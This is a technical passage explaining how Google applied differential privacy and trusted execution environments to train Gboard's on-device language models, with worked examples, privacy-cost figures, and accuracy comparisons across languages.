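
Here is an invented round with four phones, a model with two parameters and a clipping limit of 5:

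| Phone | Update | Length | Clipped update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) |
| B | (1, −2) | 2.2 | (1, −2) |
| C | (−12, 16) | 20 | (−3, 4) |
| D | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) |
| **Sum** | | | **(1, 5)** |

With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, 5. If the server draws noise values of −4 and 6, the noisy sum is (−3, 11). Dividing by four gives an average of (−0.75, 2.75). Without noise, the average of the clipped updates would be (0.25, 1.25).

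Phone C's text had an unusually large effect on the phone's update, perhaps because the owner repeated a rare phrase. Clipping cuts that effect to a quarter, and the noise then makes it hard to tell whether phone C took part. But the noise also hides what the four phones have in common, so training a useful model takes many more phones.

Bun and Steinke's formula for this kind of noise gives the privacy cost of one round:

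rho = 1 / (2 × noise multiplier²)

A noise multiplier of 1 gives a rho of 0.5, and a noise multiplier of 7 gives about 0.01. If a phone joins several rounds, the rho values from those rounds add up.

### Why phones can't supply random samples

Much of the strength of DP-FedAvg's privacy guarantee comes from picking users at random for each training round. In one of McMahan and colleagues' settings, each round used about 5,000 of 763,430 Reddit users, so each user had a 0.65% chance of taking part in a given round. With a noise multiplier of 1, epsilon was 4.6 after 5,000 rounds, at a delta of 10⁻⁹.

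Over those 5,000 rounds, an average user would take part about 33 times. If an attacker knew which rounds those were, rho would be 33 × 0.5, or 16.5, and epsilon would be about 53. The guarantee is much stronger than that because the attacker doesn't know when someone took part.

A server can't sample phones at random because they are available only when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when exactly 1,000 are available. The server must either use all of them, in which case the selection isn't random, or wait for more.

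Researchers with all their data on one server often skip random sampling too. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) points out that many researchers shuffle their data and work through it in order, then incorrectly calculate privacy as if they had drawn a fresh random sample at every step. The paper uses the same incorrect calculation for the older method in its own comparisons, to match earlier results.

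### Noise that later rounds cancel

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DP-FTRL ("differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader"), a method that doesn't need random samples. In its simplest form, the model after 100 rounds is the starting model plus the sum of 100 updates, each multiplied by the same learning rate. The model's quality therefore depends mainly on the accuracy of this running total, and the individual updates can be much noisier.

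If the server adds independent noise in every round, the standard deviation of the noise in the running total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, it is ten times that of one round. DP-FTRL slows this growth by subtracting some of the earlier noise in later rounds.

The original version does this with tree aggregation, which adds separate noise to the sum for each block of rounds. Eight rounds make 15 blocks: the eight single rounds, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the groups 1–4 and 5–8, and all eight rounds together. To get the total after round 7, the server adds the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so the total includes three pieces of noise instead of seven. After round 8, it uses the block that covers all eight rounds, so the total includes only one. The change to the model in round 8 therefore removes the three earlier pieces of noise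 and adds a new one.

The drawback is that each update now contributes to four blocks, so each block needs twice as much noise for the same privacy. With only eight rounds, this usually isn't worthwhile. With 2,048 rounds, each update contributes to 12 blocks, which need about 3.5 times as much noise as a single round would. But the running total never includes more than 11 pieces of noise, so its standard deviation is at most 11.5 times that of one round. With separate noise in every round, it would reach 45 times. (These figures are for phones that join only once.)

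In Kairouz and colleagues' tests, DP-FTRL was more accurate than the standard method when the standard method didn't use random sampling. With a modest amount of extra computing, DP-FTRL was as accurate as the standard method with random sampling.

### Matrix factorization and BLT

Tree aggregation cancels noise in a fixed pattern, and later methods search for a better one. They arrange the updates as the rows of a matrix X, with one row per round. A second matrix, A, turns the updates into running totals, AX. The designer splits A into two matrices whose product is A = BC, and the server adds noise Z in between:

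B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ

C affects how much noise the guarantee requires, and B affects how much of that noise ends up in the running totals. The designer looks for the pair that gives the most accurate totals for a given level of privacy.

In a two-round example, the server subtracts half of the first round's noise in the second. Suppose it draws 10 for the first round and −4 for the second. It adds 10 in the first round and −4 − 5 = −9 in the second, so the total noise is 1 instead of 6. Reusing the first draw reveals a little more about the first round, so all the noise has to be about 12% larger for the same guarantee, but the noise in the two-round total is still typically about 12% smaller than with separate draws.

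*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), a book-length guide, lists several names for these methods, including matrix mechanisms and factorization mechanisms. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that one version, banded matrix factorization, reduced rho for a Gboard model from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged.

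But banded matrix factorization needs a lot of memory, because the server typically has to keep noise from hundreds of earlier rounds, and each round's noise is as large as the model. With 400 rounds of noise and a model of 6.4 million parameters, the server has to store about 2.6 billion numbers. Engineers also have to estimate in advance how many rounds training will take and how long each phone will wait between turns, and the method works less well if they guess wrong.

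McMahan, Xu and Zhang's alternative, the buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) method, keeps a running summary of past noise in a few buffers. In each round, the server subtracts a fraction of each buffer from the new noise. It then shrinks each buffer and adds the result of the subtraction to it. The table shows an invented example with one buffer, where each round the server subtracts half the buffer from the new noise and then shrinks the buffer to 80% of its value.

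| Round | New draw | Buffer | Noise added | Noise in running total | Total with separate noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | −6 | 7 | −6 − 3.5 = −9.5 | −0.5 | 8 |

In practice about four buffers are enough, each the size of the model, while tree aggregation needs about 11. The researchers compared the methods on next-word prediction with posts from Stack Overflow, and measured how often each model's top prediction was right:

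| Method | Accuracy at epsilon 2 | Accuracy at epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree aggregation | 22.54% | 24.47% |
| Banded matrix factorization | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT with three buffers | 23.13% | 24.87% |

This test favored banded matrix factorization because the researchers knew the number of rounds and the time between turns exactly. BLT's main advantage is that it still works well when estimates of those two values are wrong.

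### Limits on how often a phone takes part

Without random sampling, the guarantee depends on how many rounds a phone can join (maximum participation) and how far apart those rounds must be (minimum separation). The eight-round tree shows why both matter. A phone's privacy cost depends on its contribution to each block, squared and added up:

| Rounds the phone joins | Sum of squares | rho with a noise multiplier of 7 |
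|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 5 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 0.14 |

Rounds 1 and 2 share three blocks. The phone contributes twice to each of these, which counts as 2², or 4, and its two single-round blocks add 1 each, for a total of 14. Rounds 1 and 5 share only the block that covers all eight rounds. A later second turn adds less to the total because the two turns share fewer blocks.

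This overlap is easy to miss. Kairouz and colleagues overlooked it in the first published version of their paper when they calculated the privacy guarantee for one variant of DP-FTRL, and they later corrected the proof and some of the results.

The published guarantee has to cover the worst pattern of participation in training that the limits allow. Gboard enforced the minimum separation with a timer on each phone that made it wait a set time, such as three days, before joining training again. Someone who tampers with their own phone to join more often weakens only their own protection.

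The number of phones limits how many rounds can separate one phone's turns. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, every phone has had a turn after about 153 rounds, so the minimum separation can't be longer than that. Xu and colleagues conclude that strong privacy guarantees are then difficult to achieve over 3,000 rounds, in which some phones would have to join about 20 times.

Stopping training slightly earlier can strengthen the privacy guarantee a lot. If training lasts 2,000 rounds with a minimum separation of 999 rounds, a phone could join rounds 1, 1,000 and 1,999. Stopping after round 1,998 rules out the third turn, and McMahan, Xu and Zhang expect the earlier stop to have little effect on accuracy.

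The newer Google system that Daly and colleagues describe collects encrypted text before training starts, so it can space the rounds that use each phone's data as evenly as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the older system could use a phone's data in up to eight rounds, at least 561 rounds apart. The new one could use it in three, at least 1,822 rounds apart. To reach a rho of 0.232, the old schedule needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16.

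The operator can still see which encrypted uploads the system uses in each round, though it can't read them. Google therefore can't yet claim the extra privacy that comes from random sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding which uploads are used in future work.

### Attacks on a released model

The DP guarantee holds however attackers use their copy of a model. Bun and Steinke prove that no calculation on the result of a zCDP procedure can increase rho unless it uses the private data again. For example, the search that recovered credit card numbers from models trained on Enron email uses only the finished model, so it would not increase rho for a model trained with zCDP. An attacker may still learn something about a person, but the guarantee limits how much the model can reveal.

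The DP-FTRL guarantee also covers all the unfinished models from the same training run. Xu and colleagues assume in their calculation that every noisy update is public, so the guarantee still holds if someone whose phone receives several unfinished versions compares them. They also account for later rounds cancelling some of the earlier noise.

The guarantee doesn't replace secure aggregation, because in this form of differential privacy the operator adds the noise only after combining the updates. Users also have to trust the operator to add it correctly.

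Each training run has its own limit on privacy loss, measured by rho, and Bun and Steinke show that these limits add up. Google trained one Spanish keyboard model with a rho of 0.81 and a later one with 0.35, so the total is 1.16 for someone whose phone contributed to both. At a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, the simple conversion gives an epsilon of about 11.5 for both models, compared with 9.4 for the first alone. This combined limit holds even if an attacker compares the two models, but it rises with every new version trained on that person's text. Ten models with a rho of 0.35 each would have a total rho of 3.5 and an epsilon of about 21.

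The total privacy loss can also be higher than the published figures, because Xu and colleagues' guarantee for each model covers a single training run, not the trial runs that engineers use to choose settings.

DP also reduces the privacy risk of deleting someone's data. If the company trained the old model with DP and then retrains without that person's text, the new model adds nothing to that person's total privacy loss. Comparing the two versions therefore can't reveal more about them than the old model's guarantee allows. Ordinary models have no such limit, which is why the deletion attacks on them worked.

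### Why accuracy depends on the number of users

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that differential privacy (DP) stopped their attack but made the model much less accurate. They used sentence-level DP on the Penn Treebank, the smallest of their three datasets, and planted a canary 50 times. Without DP, the model predicted the next word correctly about 23% of the time. With DP, this fell to 11.89% at an epsilon of 5 and 13.34% at an epsilon of 111.

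The canary's differential score fell from 3.94 out of 5 to 0.0005 and 0.002 in the DP models. But by then those models mostly did little more than predict the most common word of each type, such as "is" where a sentence needed a verb, so it isn't surprising that they didn't retain the canary. The formal guarantee also didn't cover the canary as a whole, because the canary appeared in many sentences.

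The noise added for differential privacy interferes less with training when the dataset is much larger. The amount of noise needed in each round depends on the largest contribution one phone can make, not on the number of phones. Suppose the clipping limit is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 7, and every phone's text would raise a certain parameter by 0.1 (invented figures, apart from the noise multiplier of 7). With 100 phones, the total increase is 10, barely more than the noise. With 6,500 phones, it is 650, while the noise stays the same.

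McMahan and colleagues showed the effect in 2017 tests on about 1.2 billion words of Reddit posts, over 1,300 times as many words as the Penn Treebank contains. All the differentially private models in the table had a noise multiplier of 1.

| Users per round | Noise in the average update | Accuracy | Epsilon (delta 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without DP | None | 17.62% | No guarantee |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 17.49% | 4.6 |
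| 1,667 | 0.006 | 17.04% | 2.3 |
| 1,250 | 0.012 | 16.33% | 2.0 |

With 5,000 users per round, differential privacy reduced accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, although training took about 60 times as much computation. Epsilon was higher than with smaller groups because each user took part more often. The researchers estimated these accuracies by training with 100 users per round and the same amount of noise in the average. To check this method, they trained a model with 1,250 users per round, which was almost exactly as accurate as the one trained with 100.

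These epsilons depend on random sampling, which phones can't provide, but larger groups also help with DP-FTRL, which doesn't need it. Xu and colleagues compared 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7. Both setups added about the same noise to the average update and produced about equally accurate models. For a phone that participates in the same rounds, rho is about 170 times smaller with a multiplier of 7 than with 0.54.

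That comparison somewhat overstates the larger group's privacy advantage, because each phone takes part more often when more phones join each round. Xu and colleagues calculate that larger groups generally still give stronger privacy, provided there are enough phones in total. DP therefore works best for a product with millions of users. For example, training for 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round takes 13 million turns, which is one turn per phone if 13 million phones share them but 13 turns per phone if one million do.

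Companies can also train the model on public web pages first, which reduces the training it needs on private text. For a British English Gboard model, this saved about 1,000 rounds.

### Can a protected update still be useful?

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues argue that if differential privacy meaningfully protected all the new text in an update as a group, a model trained with that text would behave almost the same as one trained without it. The new version then couldn't be much more useful than the old one.

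User-level differential privacy covers a person's whole update, but it protects each person separately. The model can learn a new slang word that thousands of people use, because leaving out any one of them makes little difference. The guarantee does limit how much the model can learn about a phrase that only one person types. Protection for large groups is deliberately weak. Because rho grows with the square of the group size, a rho of 0.35 for one phone becomes 350,000 for a group of 1,000, which places no practical limit on what the model can learn from them together.

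User-level differential privacy (DP) is usually the right compromise for a public keyboard, since an attacker who discovers a new slang word harms nobody. It is less suitable for a company model trained on employees' email. If 500 employees write about planned layoffs, user-level DP can limit what the model reveals about each of them, but the model may still reveal the layoffs. To hide the layoffs, the company would have to protect the update as a whole, and the model would then learn little from the email.

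## How has Google applied differential privacy to its phone keyboard?

Google first trained Gboard's next-word model on users' phones without differential privacy. It added clipping and noise in 2020 and launched its first model with a formal guarantee in February 2022. By May 2025, every Gboard language model trained with federated learning had such a guarantee. The guarantees vary a lot in strength. For next-word models, epsilon has ranged from just under 1 in Brazil to 13.69 in Portugal, largely because Portugal has far fewer phones to train on.

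### Learning from phones without noise

Gboard used to suggest next words with an n-gram model, which stores how often short sequences of words occur. Kiddon and colleagues compared it with a small neural network that they trained on phones in North America. Training took 3,000 rounds over four to five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones.

In a live test, the network's top suggestion matched the user's next word 5.82% of the time, compared with 5.24% for the n-gram model. The same network reached 5.76% when the researchers trained it on a server, using 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets.

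This training did not cap the size of any phone's update. Each round combined updates from only 100 to 500 phones, giving more weight to phones with more text. In a round of 100 phones, someone who typed a lot could account for well over 1% of the change to the model. The server discarded each update after adding it to the total, but the update's effect on the model remained.

### Clipping and noise in 2020

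Two years later, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, reported the first Gboard model trained with clipping and noise. They trained the Spanish-language model using DP-FedAvg, with 20,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds. Their settings give a noise multiplier of 0.8. They chose the settings by training the same network on public Stack Overflow posts, so the trial runs didn't use anyone's private text.

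In a live test, the model's top suggestion was right 11.03% of the time, against 10.24% for the n-gram model, and users tapped its suggestions about 4% more often. The team didn't run a live test of the same network trained without noise, so these results don't show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

To test for memorization, Google planted 27 canaries, each made of five random Spanish words, such as "domicilio mariposa haberlo cercanas partido". Fake phones carrying the canaries joined real phones in training the model. Each held 200 sentences and took part about 1,150 times, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone.

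After training, the researchers gave the model a canary's first two words and searched for the remaining three words. They also ranked the true ending against two million random ones. The table shows how many of each group's three canaries the search found, with the best rank in parentheses.

| Fake phones sharing the canary | Canary in 1 of 200 sentences | Canary in 14 of 200 | Canary in all 200 |
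|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (637,000th) | 0 (1,600th) | 0 (270,000th) |
| 4 | 0 (281,000th) | 1 (1st) | 0 (263rd) |
| 16 | 0 (3,700th) | 3 (1st) | 3 (1st) |

The search never found a canary that appeared on only one phone, even when that phone contained nothing else. When a canary appeared on four phones, it was no easier to find if it made up all 200 sentences on each phone than if it made up 14. Clipping may explain this, since it limits how much each phone can change the model, however often a sentence is repeated. But each group had only three canaries, and the team ran the experiment once because training took three weeks.

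The model memorized canaries that 16 phones repeated. A phrase that 16 people use, such as the code for an office door, can still be private, but user-level differential privacy does little to protect it. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that a strong guarantee for one phone, with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, weakens to an epsilon of 16 and a delta of 0.53 for a group of 16. A delta that high allows the epsilon limit to fail more than half the time.

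Google's team didn't claim a formal guarantee for the model. The proof for DP-FedAvg requires a random sample from a population of known size, but Google's server had access only to the phones that happened to connect. The team estimated that about 4 million phones could take part. With perfect random sampling, epsilon would have been 5.36 for 4 million phones, but 9.86 if there were only 2 million.

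### The first formal guarantee

Google solved the sampling problem by switching to DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random samples. In February 2022, McMahan and Thakurta announced a new Spanish next-word prediction model with a rho of 0.81, equivalent to an epsilon of 8.9. They believed it was the first neural network in a real product to be trained directly on users' data and announced with a formal privacy guarantee.

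Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round. A phone could take part at most once every 24 hours, so the rounds it joined were at least 313 apart. The new model was also better than the 2020 one. McMahan and Thakurta note that the US Census Bureau chose a weaker privacy guarantee than the new model's, with a rho of 2.63, for the 2020 census.

### More than twenty models and a new rule

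Google next had to repeat this for other languages, many of which have fewer users. By mid-2023, Xu and colleagues had trained and launched more than twenty Gboard models with rho between 0.2 and 2. They also announced that all future neural language models in Gboard must have differential privacy, but set no upper limit on rho or epsilon.

The table shows five of the next-word models. The change in accuracy is relative to the model that each one replaced.

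| Model | rho | Rounds | Participation limits | Estimated phones | Change in accuracy | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English, with secure aggregation | 0.25 | 1,360 | 2 turns, 622 rounds apart | 15 million | +0.15% | Neural, no DP |
| Spanish (Spain) | 0.35 | 1,900 | 3 turns, 526 rounds apart | 4.21 million | +0.48% | Neural, rho 0.81 |
| German | 0.48 | 930 | 4 turns, 212 rounds apart | 3.24 million | +12.49% | N-gram |
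| US English | 1.31 | 2,800 | 7 turns, 371 rounds apart | 13 million | +0.11% | Neural, no DP |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 1.86 | 530 | 8 turns, 54 rounds apart | 0.83 million | +7.82% | N-gram |

### Why small language communities got weaker guarantees

Each round needs the same number of phones whatever the size of the population, so phones in a small population take part more often. In Portugal, 530 rounds of 6,500 phones required about 3.4 million turns from an estimated 830,000 phones, or four turns per phone on average. The Brazilian model trained for 3,600 rounds, almost seven times as many, but Brazil had 16.6 million phones, so the average was only 1.4 turns. Brazil's rho was 0.45, compared with 1.86 for Portugal.

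Using fewer phones per round in Portugal would have left more time between each phone's contributions, but Google would then have had to reduce the noise to keep the model equally accurate.

Rho also depends on how long phones wait between turns and how many rounds training lasts. US English had about 13 million phones, enough to space each phone's turns 2,000 rounds apart, but the turns were only 371 rounds apart for the earlier of its two models. Google made phones wait just 48 hours between turns and trained that model for a long time, and its rho was 1.31. For the later model, Google raised the wait to 144 hours and trained for about half as many rounds, which cut rho to 0.25.

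Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the finished model can reveal, so it wasn't the reason for that improvement. In Spain, the version with secure aggregation had a higher rho (0.52) than the one without it (0.35).

Phones also differ in how often they connect. Daly and colleagues later found that only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model Google trained over 38 days on this older system. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times, so a large population helps less than its size suggests.

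### The settings behind the guarantees

All the models that Xu and colleagues report used 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. Google's engineers first ran small simulations on public Stack Overflow posts to find the largest amount of noise that still gave a useful model. They then increased the noise and the number of phones together.

The timers ranged from 48 to 144 hours. Engineers set them in whole days because the number of available phones rises and falls over each day. A longer wait generally strengthens the privacy guarantee, but if it is too long, the server may run out of eligible phones and training may stop. The guarantee depends on the number of training rounds between a phone's contributions, which the engineers learned only after training, when they knew how fast it had gone.

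Google trained each model on public web pages before using private text, which cut training for British English by about 1,000 rounds. This pretraining worked poorly when the model used one table both to read words and to score next words, so Google gave the new models two separate tables. This increased the size of a model with a 10,000-word vocabulary from 1.4 million parameters to 2.4 million.

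The separate tables could also make one earlier attack more relevant. During training on private text, the table for reading words should change only in the rows for words that people typed. Melis and colleagues used this pattern to identify other participants' text. But the server adds noise to all the rows, including those for unused words, before other phones receive the model.

Xu and colleagues also tried adjusting the clipping limit automatically during training, but the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They found that a fixed limit worked about as well or slightly better, and used the automatic method mainly in small trials to choose the fixed limit.

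### What happened to the quality of suggestions

In the five European next-word tests, the private models were 8 to 12% more accurate than the n-gram models they replaced, and users picked suggestions 3 to 8% more often. Most of this gain probably came from switching to a neural network, because in the 2018 test a network without differential privacy had improved on the n-gram model by a similar amount, about 11%.

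Comparisons with older neural networks that had no differential privacy are more informative, and the differences they show are small for a keyboard. Accuracy rose in all of these tests, by between 0.11% and 0.40%. Users picked suggestions slightly more often in Brazil and India, but 0.15% less often in Mexico and 0.39% less often with the first US English model.

These tests still don't show how much differential privacy reduced the models' usefulness, because the new models had also trained on public web pages. Zhang and colleagues credit this training and changes to the training settings for keeping the US English model almost as useful as the old one. A model with the extra training but no noise might have done better than either the old or the new model.

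Google also sometimes accepted a weaker privacy guarantee to improve another feature. After 1,240 rounds of training, the Spanish model predicted next words about as well as the final version. Google continued to 1,900 rounds because the model also produces longer suggestions in Gboard's version of Smart Compose, and those kept improving. Compared with the 2022 model, the longer suggestions appeared 4.2% more often after 1,240 rounds and 9.5% more often after 1,900.

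A second kind of Gboard model helps choose between possible words while someone is still typing. It has a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, so it needs more parameters. In seven language communities, users of private versions of this model had to change 0.7 to 2% fewer words and typed 0.3 to 0.8% faster.

People can contribute to both kinds of model, and the privacy losses add up. In Spain, rho was 0.35 for the next-word model and 0.89 for the word-choice model. For someone whose phone helped train both, the total rho is 1.24, or an epsilon of about 12 by the simple conversion.

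### Better noise and larger groups

By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 Gboard models with formal differential privacy guarantees, in at least 15 countries. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported the first two models with an epsilon below 1, one for Portuguese in Brazil and one for Spanish in Latin America.

Google trained the Brazilian model for 2,000 rounds over 14 days, with more than 12,000 phones in each round. Each phone could take part at most twice. Google also used banded matrix factorization, which cancels noise across rounds more efficiently than the original DP-FTRL. In Spain, switching to this method lowered epsilon from 5.37 to 3.42 with the same number of phones per round.

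For the Latin American model, Google combined phones from several countries into one large population. It then launched the model in Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela. Combining countries gives smaller communities a stronger privacy guarantee, provided one model can serve all of them well. Xu and Zhang report that the model significantly improved suggestions in many of the countries.

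### Moving to BLT

Banded matrix factorization requires engineers to predict how many rounds will pass between each phone's turns, and their predictions for Gboard were sometimes far off. In Brazil they planned for 1,000 rounds and got more than 2,000, while in Spain they planned for 400 and got about 300. BLT, the method that keeps a running summary of past noise, is less affected by such errors.

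McMahan, Xu and Zhang tested BLT on four of the word-choice models. The table compares BLT with the older method after the same number of rounds. Accuracy is the share of next words each model predicted correctly on phones set aside for testing.

| Model | Older method | rho, older | rho, BLT | Accuracy, older | Accuracy, BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Tree aggregation | 0.94 | 0.20 | 5.80% | 5.87% |
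| Portuguese (Portugal) | Tree aggregation | 1.33 | 1.11 | 13.58% | 13.76% |
| Spanish (Spain) | Banded matrix factorization | 0.29 | 0.16 | 14.07% | 13.98% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | Banded matrix factorization | 0.0245 | 0.0223 | 13.77% | 13.86% |

The Indonesian result shows the clearest improvement. Rho fell by almost 80% with no loss of accuracy, even though the phones took part about equally often under both methods. The Brazilian result had little room to improve because each phone already took part only once.

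Live tests showed little difference for users. With BLT, people in Spain changed 0.38% fewer words and typed 0.13% faster. People in Portugal also changed 0.38% fewer words but typed 0.24% more slowly.

The team then increased the number of phones per round in Portugal from 3,000 to 6,000. This shortened the gap between each phone's turns from 92 rounds to 49 and raised the maximum number of turns from four to six. But the larger groups also allowed more noise, and the engineers stopped training after 320 rounds instead of 430. Together, these changes lowered rho from 1.11 to 0.75.

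Google launched that version, which had an epsilon of 8.19. Users changed 0.91% fewer words than with the previous private model, which had an epsilon of 9.56. The Brazilian model that Google launched had an epsilon of 1.234. A test version with 12,000 phones per round reached an epsilon of 0.98 and was about as accurate, although users changed 0.13% more words than with the older method.

### Finishing the rollout in 2025

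In June 2023, Zhang and colleagues expected that by the end of the year they would replace all the remaining Gboard models that lacked differential privacy, but it took longer. The Indonesian word-choice model, for example, had no differential privacy until Google launched a BLT version with an epsilon of 2.74. By May 2025, according to McMahan, Xu and Zhang, Google had replaced every older federated learning model.

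The newer guarantees still varied. Epsilon was 4.84 for an English model, 5.73 for Spanish in Argentina, and 11.58 for Spanish in Mexico, which had an estimated 10 million phones in 2023. Mexico's guarantee is weaker than Portugal's (8.19) even though Mexico has a much larger population, so a large language community doesn't always get a strong guarantee, even with BLT.

The Indonesian model also had a new vocabulary. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google finds words missing from its dictionaries. The search runs on users' phones, again with differential privacy.

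Google has also changed the public text that its models learn from first. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) replaces the web pages with text written by large language models. The private training on phones that follows stays the same. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) report that combining artificial text with federated learning can improve both small and large models for Gboard. But McMahan, Xu and Zhang point to evidence that a keyboard model still has to learn from users' real typing to work well, even with web data and large public models available.

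Small private models can also help improve larger ones. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes using a large model to write examples of typing errors with their corrections. The researchers then give more weight to the examples that best match real phone use, based on both scores from a small, privacy-preserving model on phones and live tests with users. If the small model has a formal guarantee, using its scores causes no further privacy loss. But the live tests also draw on users' behavior, which that guarantee wouldn't cover.

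## Can outsiders check that the promised privacy protection was applied?

Until recently, nobody outside Google could check that its servers added the noise that Gboard's privacy guarantees depend on. In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced a training system, already in use for Gboard, that makes this check possible. Anyone can read the program that trains the model, and special hardware is meant to stop Google from running any other program on people's text. But phones now have to upload that text, though in encrypted form, and researchers have repeatedly broken the security of this kind of hardware in laboratory tests.

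### What users had to take on trust

With a lot of effort, a skilled phone owner could inspect the older system's software on their own phone, but they couldn't see what happened on the server, where Google added the noise. If Google reported a rho of 0.25, users had to trust that it had carried out the server-side steps correctly.

Leaving out the noise would be the simplest way to break the guarantee. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe several less obvious ways:

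- The operator could repeat a calculation with fresh noise each time and average the results. Averaging 100 runs cuts the noise to a tenth.
- It could run the calculation once with a person's data and once without, then compare the results.
- It could copy one person's data 100 times and pretend that the copies came from 100 people. The noise would then be 100 times too small.
- It could save the system's state partway through, then continue from that point more than once.

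The last of these is especially dangerous for DP-FTRL, the method Gboard uses, because DP-FTRL reuses noise from earlier rounds. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that a server could repeat a round with a different group of phones, work out the earlier noise from the results and subtract it to recover past updates. Users therefore need to know what the program does, how many times it ran and on whose data.

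### How a phone can check a distant computer

Google's new system runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on its servers, using AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares a server with others. It also blocks access by the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, so an administrator who controls the server shouldn't be able to read the data inside.

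A phone needs evidence that it is dealing with a real trusted execution environment (TEE) and not an ordinary server imitating one. The server's processor provides this through remote attestation. It calculates a fingerprint of the software in the TEE, which would change if anyone altered the software, and signs it with a key unique to that chip. The chip's maker certifies the key, so the phone can check the signature.

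People can't work out what the software does from its fingerprint, so Google publishes the source code in a form that others can turn into identical software with the same fingerprint. It also records the approved software in a transparency log, a public list designed to show any tampering with past entries. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) explains that Google uses a log called Rekor.

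Phones upload nothing until they confirm that the relevant entries are in the log. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that this check stops an operator from showing auditors one version of the software while giving certain phones another.

### Following one person's text

Suppose someone has typed "my sister is back in prison", and their phone includes the sentence in the text it prepares for training. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, the text goes through these steps:

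1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs.
2. The phone checks that the key came from the published key-service software. It also checks that the log contains the access policy, which lists the programs that may process the text.
3. The phone encrypts the text, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. When Google has enough uploads, it starts the training program in a TEE. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the software matches the policy.
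5. The main TEE shares the work with other TEEs after checking their software too. Together they train the model on the text, with the noise added inside the TEEs.
6. The program releases noised versions of the model to Google. The text itself remains encrypted everywhere outside the TEEs.

The access policy contains the entire training program, so publishing the policy also publishes the program. In an example in the paper, the program stops with an error if the rho it calculates exceeds the maximum of 0.58.

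The key service also keeps a record of each program's progress, which prevents the repeated runs that Eichner and colleagues warn about. Suppose a program releases a model every ten training rounds and crashes during round 206. It can restart from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because an earlier restart would release the result of round 200 a second time with different noise. An operator who restarted the key service to wipe this record would also destroy the keys needed to read the text.

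The new system also fixes a weakness of secure aggregation, where fake phones could leave out their share of the noise. In the new system, the training program adds all the noise, so the differential privacy guarantee for a real phone holds even if the operator controls every other phone.

### Reading the published programs

A phone checks that the access policy is public but can't check whether the policy protects the phone's owner well. If Google published a program that added too little noise, phones would still send their owners' text until somebody noticed. Eichner and colleagues accept this risk because auditors could reliably detect a bad policy, which they couldn't do when the program was secret.

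The hardware would correctly run even a poorly designed program. A sample program in Daly and colleagues' paper, meant only to show how programmers use the system, sums numbers from people's phones and adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the total. It doesn't limit how much one person can contribute, so it wouldn't provide differential privacy.

TEEs and differential privacy protect people from different attackers. The TEE keeps the server's operator from reading the text or changing the training program, while differential privacy protects against anyone who has the finished model. If Google trained a model in a perfect TEE without adding noise, the model could still reveal private phrases. If someone broke into the TEE, they could read the uploaded text even if the released model had a strong differential privacy guarantee.

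Google can also supply some settings when the program starts, and these don't appear in the log, so auditors have to check that the published program remains private whatever settings it receives. Google can keep some of the processing of each person's data secret in the same way, provided the program handles each person's data separately before it combines the results.

An auditor would also have to examine the software on the phone, because Google writes the code that runs the phone's checks. Google has published a guide to inspecting the records for its earlier analytics system and invited outside researchers to evaluate its claims.

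### Earlier uses in Gboard and Recorder

Eichner and colleagues published the general design in 2024, and Google first used it in Gboard to discover new words. A keyboard needs to learn popular new words without revealing a surname or password that only one person types. In the system that Van Overveldt and Ramage describe, phones upload encrypted lists of words missing from their dictionaries. A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) limits how many words each phone can contribute, counts how often each word appears, adds noise to the counts and releases only words whose noisy counts pass a threshold.

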